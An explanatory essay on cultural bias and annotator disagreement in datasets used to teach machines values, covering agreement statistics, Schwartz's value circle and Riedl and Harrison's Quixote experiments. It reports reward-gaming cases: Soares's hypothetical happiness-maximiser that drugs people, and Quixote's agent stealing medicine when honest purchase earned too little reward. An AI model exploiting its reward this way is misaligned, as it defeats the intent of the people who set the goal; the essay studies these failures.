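# Cultural bias in the texts used to teach machines values, and why annotators disagree about which values a text expresses

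## How machines are taught values from text, and how agreement is measured

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research. It aims to build machines that act on human values learned from data, instead of on rules a programmer wrote in advance. Much of that data is text. Researchers have trained models on children's comics, plot summaries, arguments and social media posts, and have usually paid people (annotators) to mark the norms or values in each passage.

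The writers and annotators of these texts all belonged to particular societies, and two annotators often name different values for the same sentence. A model may therefore have learned something that most people share, or the habits of one country's comic-strip writers and survey workers. It is impossible to tell which from the model's accuracy score alone.

### Why designers turn to text

The case for learning values from data starts with the difficulty of writing them down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a superintelligent machine whose goal is to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. A designer can add prohibitions, but each one blocks only one kind of plan. Soares illustrates this with an early proposal for a machine that maximises signs of human happiness. Its best plan would be to build vast numbers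 of smiling puppets. If the designer requires real humans, the best plan becomes drugging them, and if drugs are forbidden, it becomes stimulating their brains directly. The designer would never finish adding prohibitions, because the machine would still be maximising the wrong quantity.

He suggests solving this with labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, which might teach values the way labelled examples teach a program to recognise cats. Hardly anyone could write a formal test for a cat in a video, yet a program can learn one from examples. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) draws a similar conclusion from machine translation. People express their values in language, so statistical methods may capture those values better than any set of rules people could write about themselves.

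Text has a rival here, which is to watch what people do and infer what they want. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, give several reasons why demonstrations are hard to rely on. What a machine learns from one often fails to carry over to a new setting. Collecting enough of them takes a long time, and a machine that learns on the job may do harm until it has finished. People also find it hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. (How would one show a robot, by example, that one is refraining from theft?)

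A story can describe a theft and how people react to it without a real theft taking place. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) turned a set of stories into a reward function, the numerical score that a learning agent tries to increase. They had commissioned the stories from online workers. Frazier and colleagues object that this is still expensive, so they looked for existing stories that already had labels.

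Text leaves out detail. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out that stories may be too coarse to teach something like driving a car. Soares proposed collecting ratings of outcomes in the world, whereas dataset builders collect ratings of sentences. A model can learn to mark a sentence about forgery as bad, but an agent that uses the model might still commit forgery.

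### From a pile of texts to a training signal

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides value learning into identifying the values that matter in a situation, estimating how people rank them, and combining the rankings of different people. Someone who builds a labelled dataset chooses texts and a list of values, recruits annotators, collects and merges their labels, and trains a model. Cultural bias can enter at each of these steps, usually through a decision that seemed purely practical.

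The choice of texts is an obvious place for cultural bias to enter. Frazier and colleagues used *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the behavior is already labeled. Manners have changed since the strip began, and the researchers kept only strips from 1995 to 2017, so the labels reflect a particular period as well as a particular country. For a later test they used *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of story plots. They kept 900 of its 1,462 plot events after removing the overtly racist or misogynistic ones, which was sensible by the standards of 2019.

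Newer material is filtered in its own ways. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the feeds of 281 American users of X and kept only those in English. They then used a language model, GPT-4o, to score the posts for 19 values and picked extra examples of the rare ones. The model's scores therefore affected which posts the human annotators saw.

Annotators then work from a list of values and can report only what is on it. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) brings together 16 datasets based on four frameworks. One of them, Morality-as-Cooperation, has labels for heroism and property, but the five standard labels of another, Moral Foundations Theory, include neither. An annotator using those five labels would have to describe a passage about a man who defends his neighbour's field in other terms.

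Researchers tend to recruit annotators who are easy to reach. Frazier and colleagues hired US-based workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Epstein and colleagues recruited more carefully. Their 1,079 annotators had a median age of 45, and nearly equal numbers leaned Democrat and Republican, though this balanced the group only within US politics.

The way annotators give their labels also affects the results. Epstein and colleagues arranged their 19 values as a tree. Raters first judged a few broad groups of values and then opened only the branches they had marked as present. This saves a great deal of time, but a rater who sees nothing of the group "conservation" in a post is never asked whether the post expresses tradition.

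Dataset builders then have to merge the annotators' labels. Frazier and colleagues collected five labels for each *Plotto* event and discarded every event with more than one dissenter, which left 555 of 900. For a second test set, of science fiction plot summaries, they discarded every passage with even one dissenter, which left 445 of 800. Across the two sets, they discarded about two passages in five. This method, called consensus filtering, carries a cultural risk because it is likely to remove passages that people from different backgrounds read differently. Other builders take a majority vote, or keep the split as a "soft label" that records what share of annotators chose each answer.

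Training is not a neutral step, because the designer decides what to test the model against. Soares retells an old parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden in woods. It did very well on photographs held back from training but badly on new ones, because all the tank pictures were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny one. The held-back photographs had the same flaw, so testing on them could not reveal it. Testing misses a cultural slant in the same way when every text and label shares it. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect Western, specifically American, norms, and they suggest retraining on texts from other cultures if suitable ones can be found.

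### Values, norms and moral judgements

These datasets variously label norms, moral judgements or values, although their builders often call all three "values". A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a given kind of situation, such as "Young people should give up their seats to the old". A moral judgement is a verdict on one act, such as "He was wrong to stay seated", said of a boy who kept his seat on a crowded bus while an old woman stood. A value is a broad goal, such as tradition or care for others, that guides a person's choices across situations, and it may lie behind both the norm and the judgement.

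Schwartz (2022), the psychologist whose list of values many datasets use, likewise holds that values apply across actions and situations, while norms and attitudes usually refer to particular ones. The glossary entry *norms*, from the biodiversity body IPBES, adds that norms are "ought to" statements that rest on a society's underlying values.

Norms and values do not correspond one to one. One passenger gives up a bus seat out of kindness and another to avoid disapproving looks, and Schwartz remarks that any behaviour typically has implications for more than one value. So a dataset of norms does not show which values its texts express, and a model trained on norms may learn how to behave on one country's buses without learning anything that would help on another's.

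Labels may not measure the concept that researchers define. Frazier and colleagues define normative behaviour as behaviour that conforms to a society's expected norms, but they asked the workers who labelled the *Plotto* events whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. People can find an act unsurprising and still think it wrong, as readers of crime fiction often do. The workers may well have understood what the researchers meant, but anyone who uses such labels should check which question the annotators answered before deciding what the labels mean.

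### Two lists of values

For Schwartz, basic values are broad goals that a person or group carries from one situation to the next, ranks by importance and steers by. In 1992 he proposed ten of them. He argued that they are probably universal, because they grow out of needs that all people face: those of the body, of social coordination, and of the survival of groups. (Whether they really are universal is a matter of dispute.)

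The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and people can pursue them together, while opposite values tend to conflict. Defying authority, for instance, fits with self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. The values fall into four higher-order groups, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values.

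| Higher-order group | The 10 values | What each aims at | The 19 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Self-direction–thought, self-direction–action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Shared by openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
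| | Power | Status, control over people and resources | Power–dominance, power–resources; face (on the border with security) |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Security–personal, security–societal |
| | Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking rules | Conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal |
| | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition; humility (on the border with self-transcendence) |
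| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Benevolence–caring, benevolence–dependability |
| | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |

Schwartz called his division of values arbitrary in 1992, and he and his co-authors have since compared his circle of values to the continuum of colours. If one annotator marks a passage as tradition and another marks it as conformity, they may be like two people who call the same paint blue and turquoise. A disagreement between tradition and stimulation would be much more serious, because those values are far apart on the circle.

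To test the 19 values, Schwartz and colleagues gave questionnaires to 6,059 people in ten countries, about two thirds of them university students. Each question described a person with certain goals, and respondents said how much that person resembled them. The answers largely supported the 19 distinctions and their order around the circle. But respondents were reporting their own priorities, while annotators have to say what someone else's sentence expresses. Even if the circle describes people's priorities very well, annotators may still disagree about which values a sentence expresses.

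In one example from Chen and colleagues, a text argues that women are better managers than men because "They are good time managers". Human annotators gave it the Schwartz label "achievement", which seems natural. Another text in the same collection calls for a ban on homeschooling because it "denies children critical life skills", and the annotators labelled that one "tradition". Their reasoning here is harder to reconstruct, though perhaps they saw school itself as the tradition. The language model that Chen and colleagues were testing did not give the homeschooling text that label.

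Moral Foundations Theory is narrower than Schwartz's list. It covers only moral concerns, so it leaves out ambition and the love of novelty. In Chen and colleagues' summary, moral attitudes arise from five intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Annotators gave the label authority to a tweet in their collection urging parents to "Teach your kids to OBEY THE LAW". Annotators using Schwartz's list might have chosen conformity or security instead, and a model trained on those labels would learn a different value from the same tweet.

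### Measuring agreement

Epstein and colleagues showed annotators a post pointing out that not all disabilities are visible. The annotators all agreed that it strongly expresses universalism–concern and does not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from looking at a stranger, while others saw much less of that in it. Researchers need a numerical measure of agreement to find out how common such disagreements are across a whole dataset.

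The simplest is raw agreement, the share of passages to which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the rate at which two annotators would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

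Cohen's kappa compares two particular annotators, but most datasets have more than two, and often different ones for each passage. Fleiss' kappa handles several annotators per passage. It averages the share of annotator pairs who agree on each passage and calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, but it needs the same number of labels on each passage. Krippendorff's alpha works even when some labels are missing. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and can give some disagreements more weight than others. On a scale from 0 to 6, for example, a 5 against a 6 can count as a small disagreement and a 0 against a 6 as a large one. A researcher could similarly count tradition against conformity as a small disagreement.

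The effect of correcting for chance depends on how common the value is. Suppose two annotators judge whether passages express tradition, using two collections of 100 passages each. Few passages in the first collection express it, compared with about half in the second.

| | Tradition is rare | Tradition is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 5 | 45 |
| Both say no | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
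| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the rare-value case, each annotator says yes to 10 passages and no to 90. By chance, they would both say yes 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both say no 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. With observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In the common-value case, each annotator says yes to half the passages, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

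When a value is rare, two annotators can agree on 90% of passages and still disagree on most of those where either of them sees it. In the first collection, at least one annotator saw tradition in 15 passages, but both saw it in only 5. Nearly all of their agreement is on passages where neither of them saw tradition. In a more extreme case, one annotator marks 10 passages and the other marks none. Raw agreement is still 90%, but kappa is exactly 0, and the second annotator may be unable to recognize tradition at all. With 19 values on the list, most passages will lack most of them, so most values will be rare.

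However, kappa can also be low because a value is rare. Suppose that every passage has a right answer and that two annotators each get about 5.3% of passages wrong, independently of each other. If half the passages express tradition, the annotators will on average produce the right-hand column of the table, with a kappa of 0.80. If only about 5.3% do, the same annotators with the same error rate will produce the left-hand column, with a kappa of 0.44. A low kappa on a rare value is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that annotators understand the value differently or come from cultures that do.

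Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha share this sensitivity. To help readers interpret an agreement figure, dataset builders should report it separately for each value, along with how often annotators said yes and the sampling method. When researchers add extra examples of rare values, as Epstein and colleagues did, they change the proportion of yes answers, so the kappa they obtain may not hold for an ordinary feed.

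## Arguments that texts carry a culture and that value labels need not converge

Harrison and Riedl's experiment with commissioned stories was a small test of their broader proposal, in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), that a machine able to read and understand stories could learn the values tacitly held by the culture that produced them. In interviews, Riedl said the machine would "reverse engineer" those values.

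*Computational Narrative Intelligence* (Riedl, 2016) argues more broadly that computers could learn a society's values from its fiction, since humanity has no user manual for them to read. This fiction ranges from the fable of George Washington and the cherry tree to novels written purely to entertain. Its protagonists act out the values of their culture, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. Stories also describe what characters are thinking, which someone watching real people cannot see. Riedl uses "machine enculturation" to mean giving computers a society's norms, customs, values and etiquette so that they can relate to people and avoid harming them.

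### Can a machine recover a culture's values from its stories?

Riedl told a reporter for WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that stories "implicitly encode the values of the writers", and that recovering those values would give a machine the morals of a society. Treating writers' values as their society's is fairly safe for queueing or paying for medicine, where writers probably think much as their neighbours do, but less safe for religion or obedience to parents, where a society's novelists may have unusual opinions.

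Even writers who share their neighbours' values may not write them down. Riedl himself notes that writers leave out whatever they expect their readers to know already, and that any story interesting enough to tell is in some sense an outlier. A newspaper report of a bank robbery, for example, concentrates on what made that robbery different from others, so a machine could read thousands of such reports without learning what bank robberies have in common.

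Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured the problem in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, where "murdered" appears roughly four times as often as "breathed". They explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. Everyone knows that people breathe, so hardly anyone mentions it. In a comparison that comes close to a social norm, "was late" appears about 15 times as often as "was on time" (though some of those will be sentences like "it was late"). A program that treated frequent behaviour as approved behaviour would label being late as something people ought to do.

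A cleverer program could infer the norm from the complaint. If someone writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", a reader can infer that dropped glasses often do break, and Gordon and Van Durme describe earlier work that extracted general rules from sentences of this kind. Riedl likewise suggests that a story about something going wrong lets a reader infer what normally happens. The same method might work for manners. "He was an hour late and didn't even apologise" implies that people should be punctual and that they should apologise when they are late. The method fails for norms that nobody breaks and for norms whose violations nobody mentions. It also recovers what people expect, which may differ from what they approve of. For example, "For once the minister didn't lie" implies that the minister usually lies, but not that the writer approves of lying.

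Gordon and Van Durme also suggest that the more people value something, the more likely they are to report on it, even when it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire in California give the number of homes destroyed, but not the number of chipmunks killed. This helps Riedl's case, because a text may be a decent guide to what its writers care about even if it is a poor guide to how often things happen. But Gordon and Van Durme add that the bias varies with genre. A machine trained on sports pages would learn a different picture of a society's concerns from one trained on business news.

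Riedl thought more text would at least partly solve the problem. In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, he argued that it is always safer to supply more data than the machine needs. The closest test of this idea is *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), which studied the captions used to train models to connect images with language. People rarely write that a cat is to the left of a dog, and the researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions in one collection of billions contained this kind of spatial information. Increasing the size of the models and datasets did not by default give the models the missing skills. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help either, presumably because people everywhere leave out the same things.

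More demanding instructions did help, producing two to three times as many captions that counted objects or described their positions for the same photographs. Captions differ from norms, though, and a model that cannot tell left from right may still identify stealing as wrong. Current language models can explain that customers pay for their medicine, so they do learn a lot that people seldom spell out. But the finding is still a warning that a larger collection may lack what all its writers considered too obvious to mention.

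Riedl's remedy was also to ask people for stories. In the Science Friday radio interview *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong*, he described very plain ones in which John walks to the bank, withdraws money and stands in line. He said that people telling stories this simple tend to describe what *should* happen. This gets the dull parts onto the page, but it weakens the original hypothesis, because the machine now learns from answers to a researcher's request, and the values in them are those of the people who took the job.

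The next difficulty is that heroes sometimes break moral rules. The system that Riedl and Harrison built earned a reward whenever it acted like a story's protagonist, according to Georgia Tech's press release of the same title (2016). Robin Hood is a protagonist and a thief. A reader who already disapproves of robbery can see that he is an exception because he robs the rich and gives to the poor. A machine being trained on the story to judge whether robbery is wrong has only the example of a popular hero who robs people.

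Riedl answers that antiheroes are a small minority and that villains are usually punished. A learning system picks out patterns that repeat, so it should learn the common values. That seems plausible for theft. It works less well for violence, because heroes who shoot people are common in popular films. The repeated pattern there is a convention of the genre, since most audiences who cheer for these heroes would be appalled to see a neighbour do the same.

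The system's name illustrates the danger. Riedl and Harrison called it Quixote, after Cervantes's character, who reads stories about knights and adopts their values. Things go badly for Don Quixote, who ends up attacking windmills, because the stories do not describe the society he lives in.

Even if every story faithfully recorded its author's values, a collection would contain only stories that someone published and someone else kept. A tale that a grandmother tells her family in a language with few publishers will probably never be included. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), an essay on multilingual language models, argues that relying heavily on frequent or majority-culture text leaves blind spots that could become permanent as developers retrain models on text that other models wrote. The essay is more about language and cultural references than values, but its reasoning applies to values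 too.

Riedl opposes picking out suitable stories, because a curator would be claiming to know better than society as a whole what is right. He wants the machine to read everything, from the Bible to science fiction, so that it can find the average. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist whom Vice also interviewed, called the choice of stories "a political question" and saw no way to avoid filtering. Moreno seems to be right, because publishers, librarians and the people who decide which books to scan have all made selections before the researcher starts. A researcher who declines to choose accepts those selections.

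Averaging the values in a society's stories is also a choice. Suppose 70% of the stories praise obedience and 30% praise defiance. A machine that learns the most common value will learn obedience but not that the society is divided, which may be the most important thing to know about it. Riedl agrees that cultures are not monolithic, and he told Science Friday that a machine meant for another society should learn from stories collected there.

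Wierzbicka (2010) argues in *'Story'* that "story" is a peculiarly English concept. She says German has no corresponding word, which is why the novelist Günter Grass used the English one in his German prose. If she is right, researchers who ask people in several countries for "a story" may not be asking for the same thing in each.

### Why one passage can have several value labels

In Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a hungry grasshopper. Wu and Piper (2026) use the fable in *Lessons Without Borders?* to illustrate how far two readers can differ. One may conclude that hard work pays off, while another, whom they describe as more collectivist, may conclude that those who have plenty should share. They did not count how many readers take each side.

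On Schwartz's list, the first lesson best fits achievement and the second fits benevolence. Those values lie on opposite sides of his circle, so the disagreement is serious, even though both readers understood the plot.

An annotator who has to name "the value in this passage" might be answering any of several questions:

| Question | A possible answer for the fable |
|---|---|
| What does the ant value? | Security, since it stores food for the winter |
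| What does the grasshopper value? | Hedonism, in versions where it sings all summer |
| What does the teller recommend? | Achievement, if the teller admires the ant's hard work |
| What lesson does the reader draw? | Benevolence, if the reader thinks the ant was cruel |

All four answers could be correct. Four annotators who gave them would have zero agreement, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a clash of values. Clear instructions to label the same thing, such as the teller's view, would remove much of the problem. But if annotators are asked for the lesson a reader draws, even clear instructions won't produce a single answer, because the lesson depends on who is reading. Wu and Piper describe it as a product of cues in the text, values that the reader's culture shares and the reader's own expectations.

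Annotators also disagree about the values in plain arguments, which have no characters to complicate the labelling. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument from a dataset that defends a multi-party political system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator labelled this universalism, and another chose achievement and personal security. A third person might have expected self-direction, given the mention of fresh ideas.

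Homayounirad and colleagues suggest how the two annotators may have chosen their labels. Several parties could give everyone an equal opportunity, which points to universalism, or they could solve problems more effectively, making citizens safer, which points to security. The writer never explained what fresh ideas are good for, presumably because it seemed obvious, and each annotator seems to have filled in a different reason. Leaving things unsaid therefore hides norms from the machine and also forces annotators to guess at the values behind a sentence.

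### Is there a list of values that everyone shares?

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters. The most hopeful view comes from Schwartz's work. If his basic values are universal, one list of labels could serve for texts and annotators from anywhere, even if societies differ in their priorities. A Norwegian and a Nigerian could rank tradition very differently and still agree that a passage expresses it.

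Moral Foundations Theory gives a similar reason to hope that annotators can agree on which moral concerns a text expresses. According to the theory, different groups share the same few moral intuitions but weigh them differently, which is why groups such as liberals and conservatives reach different verdicts. If so, an American conservative and an American liberal might agree that a passage is about authority but disagree about whether the authority deserves respect.

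Schwartz's surveys in many countries are evidence for his view, but critics have two replies. The first concerns who answered the questions. Psychologists have long relied on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. University students, who are the easiest people to recruit, made up most of the sample for the 19 values. Students in different countries may resemble one another more than they resemble their own grandparents, so a structure that holds among them could fail to hold in a village where few people finished school.

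The second reply is that a questionnaire may not measure the same thing everywhere. Asked whether it is important to do as one's parents wish, people in one country may think of obedience, while people in another may think of caring for the old. Their scores would look comparable, but the first would measure conformity and the second benevolence. Researchers can check for this by testing for measurement invariance, which means that each question relates to the value behind it in the same way in every country. A set of values could show roughly the same circular order everywhere and still fail the stricter versions of this test. A common list would then be a reasonable rough guide, but comparing countries' scores for tradition would be a mistake.

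The lists of values may also be incomplete. Wu and Piper say that neither Schwartz's values nor the moral foundations cover the full range of lessons that readers take from stories. One of the human-written lessons they collected was "Fate always finds you", which doesn't clearly fit either list. An annotator who had to choose a label would probably pick the closest one, and two annotators might disagree about which is closest.

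These objections are stronger against using Schwartz's list as a precise instrument than against his broader idea that most societies recognise something like security, care and tradition, and they don't refute him. But dataset builders need a precise instrument, because annotators have to apply the labels to one sentence at a time.

### Should a machine learn the code of its community?

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* that a universal moral code for machines is difficult or even impossible to construct. They propose that a machine should acquire the moral and cultural codes of the community it works in, as a child does. Riedl holds much the same view, but would have the machine learn from stories, while Oliveira and colleagues would have it watch what people do.

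The researchers tested the idea with a cooking game and 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player made onion soup in a kitchen next to a computer-controlled cook who had further to walk for onions. The player could pass onions across, but this left less time to make soup. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White players shared 0.14. They then trained a separate machine on each group's behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out from what people do what rewards they seem to be pursuing. The machine trained on Latino players put a higher value on sharing, both in the original kitchen and in six new ones.

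So a machine can learn a difference between two groups' averages, but it is less clear that the difference amounts to two moral codes. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in how much people shared, so players within each group differed widely. Gender had a larger effect than ethnic group, with men sharing more than women. If average differences justify building a machine for each culture, they would seem to justify one for each gender too. Players who received help from the computer in the second round also shared more in the third, and a habit that changes within a few minutes may depend more on the situation than on anyone's values.

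Still, the proposal has an obvious appeal. A visitor who insists on the manners of home is a nuisance, and a machine might be a worse one. Its weak point is that someone has to decide where a community begins and ends, and whose behaviour counts as typical of it. (Whether a community's code is morally right is a separate problem.)

### Should annotators' differences be kept?

Perspectivism is the view that annotators' disagreements on subjective tasks are informative and that researchers should keep them. Homayounirad and colleagues argue that a majority vote or an enforced consensus can hide how subjective a judgement was, and may even promote biases from the annotation process. They draw on value pluralism, the philosophical view that people can legitimately hold different moral frameworks. On this view, the two annotators who read the multi-party argument differently have each reported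 something true about how people understand it.

One objection is that annotators sometimes disagree by mistake. Homayounirad and colleagues count an argument as subjective if at least one annotator gives it a different set of values from the others, so an accidental click counts as much as a considered opinion. Adding annotators also makes it more likely that at least one will differ, and with enough of them nearly every argument would count as subjective.

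Their experiments only partly support perspectivism. A model trained to predict directly where annotators would disagree did much better than random guessing, which suggests that the disagreement was not just noise. Vague sentences could still have caused it, since they would divide readers whatever their values. When the researchers instead tried to predict each annotator's labels and derive the disagreements from those, the results were worse than guessing. One might have hoped for better if each annotator had a stable perspective, although the models may have been too weak to find it. The annotators all had Western backgrounds, so a difference between Western and non-Western cultures cannot explain their disagreements.

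### What each view predicts about annotators

The views of Schwartz and of Oliveira and colleagues have fairly direct consequences for annotators, although annotators were not their subject. The table lists these consequences beside those of perspectivism.

| | Shared value structure | Community codes | Perspectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators from one community | Mostly agree | Mostly agree | Often disagree, each in a consistent way |
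| Annotators from different communities | Agree almost as well | Disagree much more | May disagree more, but individuals still differ |
| Values they mix up | Mainly neighbours on the circle | Those that the communities treat differently | Any, including opposites |
| Effect of better definitions and practice | Removes most disagreement | Removes it within a community but not between them | Leaves much of it in place |
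| What a majority vote discards | Mainly mistakes | The readings of smaller communities, if the pool is mixed | Legitimate minority readings |

Each of these views could be right about different passages. A theft from a pharmacy might get the same label almost everywhere, while people who grew up in the same street disagree about which values the fable of the ant expresses. An average across a whole dataset would hide this difference.

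Low agreement alone would not prove any of these arguments, because annotators also disagree when they are tired or are answering different questions about the same passage. A useful check is to show them the same passages again some weeks later. If an annotator labels the fable "achievement" in March and "benevolence" in April, her disagreement with a colleague in March is poor evidence about her culture or perspective.

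## Two systems that learned norms from stories

Riedl, Harrison and their colleagues built two systems to test whether machines can learn norms from stories. The first, Quixote (2016), rewarded a simulated agent for acting out stories about particular situations, such as collecting a prescription. The second, a 2019 classifier, learned to separate good behaviour from bad in the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*. Both are early work. In the press release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl called Quixote "a primitive first step" towards moral reasoning, and the classifier was trained on fewer than 1,400 sentences. The systems are small enough that one can follow nearly every decision that went into them, including several that determined whose norms the machine would learn.

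### From stories to rewards

Quixote collected stories using a method that Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues developed in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (2012) to spare programmers from writing out social knowledge by hand. An earlier model of how to behave in a restaurant needed 87 rules, and a game about a school prom needed more than 5,000. Li and colleagues instead paid anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk to write short accounts of familiar situations, such as taking a date to the cinema. The workers had to use the character names provided, put one action in each sentence and avoid conditionals, because computers of the time had difficulty with more complicated language.

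A program then grouped sentences that seemed to describe the same action, such as "John orders food" and "Mary orders a burger", and treated each group as one event. In Quixote, the program threw away any sentence that didn't fit a group. This removes mistakes, but it can also remove unusual customs. If two storytellers out of sixty mention taking off their shoes at the door, the program may well discard both sentences as noise.

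Some of the knowledge that Li and colleagues hoped to capture is quite local. They wanted an agent to know that people order drinks before food and buy popcorn before finding their seats. A visitor might like to know these habits, but failing to follow them doesn't wrong anybody.

The merged stories form a plot graph. *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) defines this graph as a record of which events can happen, which must come before others, and which never occur in the same story. Some events may be optional. Quixote unrolls the graph into a "trajectory tree", in which each path from the root to the tip of a branch is one complete, acceptable story.

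The agent then practises in a simulated world by trial and error, while the tree keeps track of how much of a story it has acted out. It earns a reward for carrying out the next event on any branch and loses a point for every other action. (Without the tree, an agent rewarded for entering a bank could collect the reward forever by walking in and out.) In the pharmacy experiment, the reward for an event was

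reward = 10 × share of stories that contain the event

An event that appears in every story earns 10 points, and one that appears in a tenth of the stories earns 1. The formula treats events as important if storytellers mention them often.

### The pharmacy errand

Harrison and Riedl's simulated town contained a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring medicine home. Weak drugs required only money. The strong drugs, which the agent was supposed to prefer, also required a prescription, and a quarter of medical examinations failed to produce one. The agent could also steal what it needed. An agent rewarded only for coming home with the drugs would tend to steal, since that takes the fewest actions.

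Harrison and Riedl drew the pharmacy plot graph by hand and used it to generate 213 versions of the errand, although Georgia Tech publicised Quixote as building on crowdsourced stories. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic gave it no prescription, it went to the bank and then tried the doctor. If the doctor gave it none either, it bought the weak drugs.

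So a reward built from a plot graph can stop an agent from stealing. We can learn little from the experiment about whether a machine can find a culture's norms in its stories, because the researchers had put the norms there themselves. Riedl acknowledged in Science Friday's *How do you teach a robot right from wrong* that the team was "still at a simpler stage", partly because it is hard to work out which morals and values a story contains.

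The graph has only 13 events, but they are based on several assumptions: the patient sees a doctor in person, gets cash from a bank and pays at the counter. In Scotland, where prescriptions are free, a patient who collects the medicine and leaves without paying has done nothing wrong. The graph also omits waiting in line, although the press release gave waiting patiently as an example of what Quixote would teach a robot.

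Harrison and Riedl also showed replays of the errand to 83 people and asked which of two agents behaved in a more humanlike way. Viewers preferred Quixote's agent to one rewarded only for getting the drugs in 74 of 108 comparisons. Against an agent modelled on three human players, it won 14 of 91 comparisons, lost 42 and tied the rest. The human players had kept trying to get a prescription before they did anything else, while Quixote's agent went to the bank between two examinations. That may look odd, but there is nothing wrong with it, so the viewers' preferences don't measure how well the agent had learned any norm.

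The researchers also deleted events from the tree one at a time. The agent usually still behaved acceptably, but it went back to stealing when the deleted event was withdrawing money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs. Buying an item takes two actions, asking for it and then paying, while stealing takes one. The agent loses a point for each unrewarded action, so once buying earns nothing, it loses two points by buying and one by stealing.

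The agent also stole in some runs where the event was still there. A program matched story events to the agent's possible actions by the similarity of their wording, and it matched "Buy Strong Drugs" both to purchasing them and to picking them up. The agent picked them up and left unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step. According to a LessWrong forum post titled *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said of the result that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal". That preference lasts only while some story event gives the agent enough reward for acting honestly. If writers leave out a norm because everyone knows it, an agent like this one will do whatever is quickest.

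### A bank robbery in sixty stories

Crowd workers did write the stories for Quixote's other test, Robbery World. The 60 stories came from an earlier project on generating fiction automatically, *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013). Its researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to describe how they thought a bank robbery would happen, with John as the robber and Sally as the teller. In the example Harrison and Riedl print, John shows Sally his gun, she hands over the money, he leaves, she calls the police, and a court convicts him. Harrison and Riedl don't say which country the workers came from.

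In this test, the program controlled John, Sally and the police. Without stories, it learned strange robberies. When any ending earned the reward, the police turned up at once and arrested John before he took anything. When the reward depended on John leaving with the money, he opened the cash register himself and walked out without dealing with anyone. Once the researchers matched story events to actions by hand, Quixote acted out a robbery much like the ones in the stories.

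Harrison and Riedl counted this as a success because they were testing whether the behaviour matched one of the plots used in training. But the same method that had taught an agent to pay for medicine had now taught one to rob a bank at gunpoint. Quixote learned how people expect a situation to unfold, and the researchers chose the situation. If they had asked for stories about a day at work in a bank, it would presumably have learned to serve customers.

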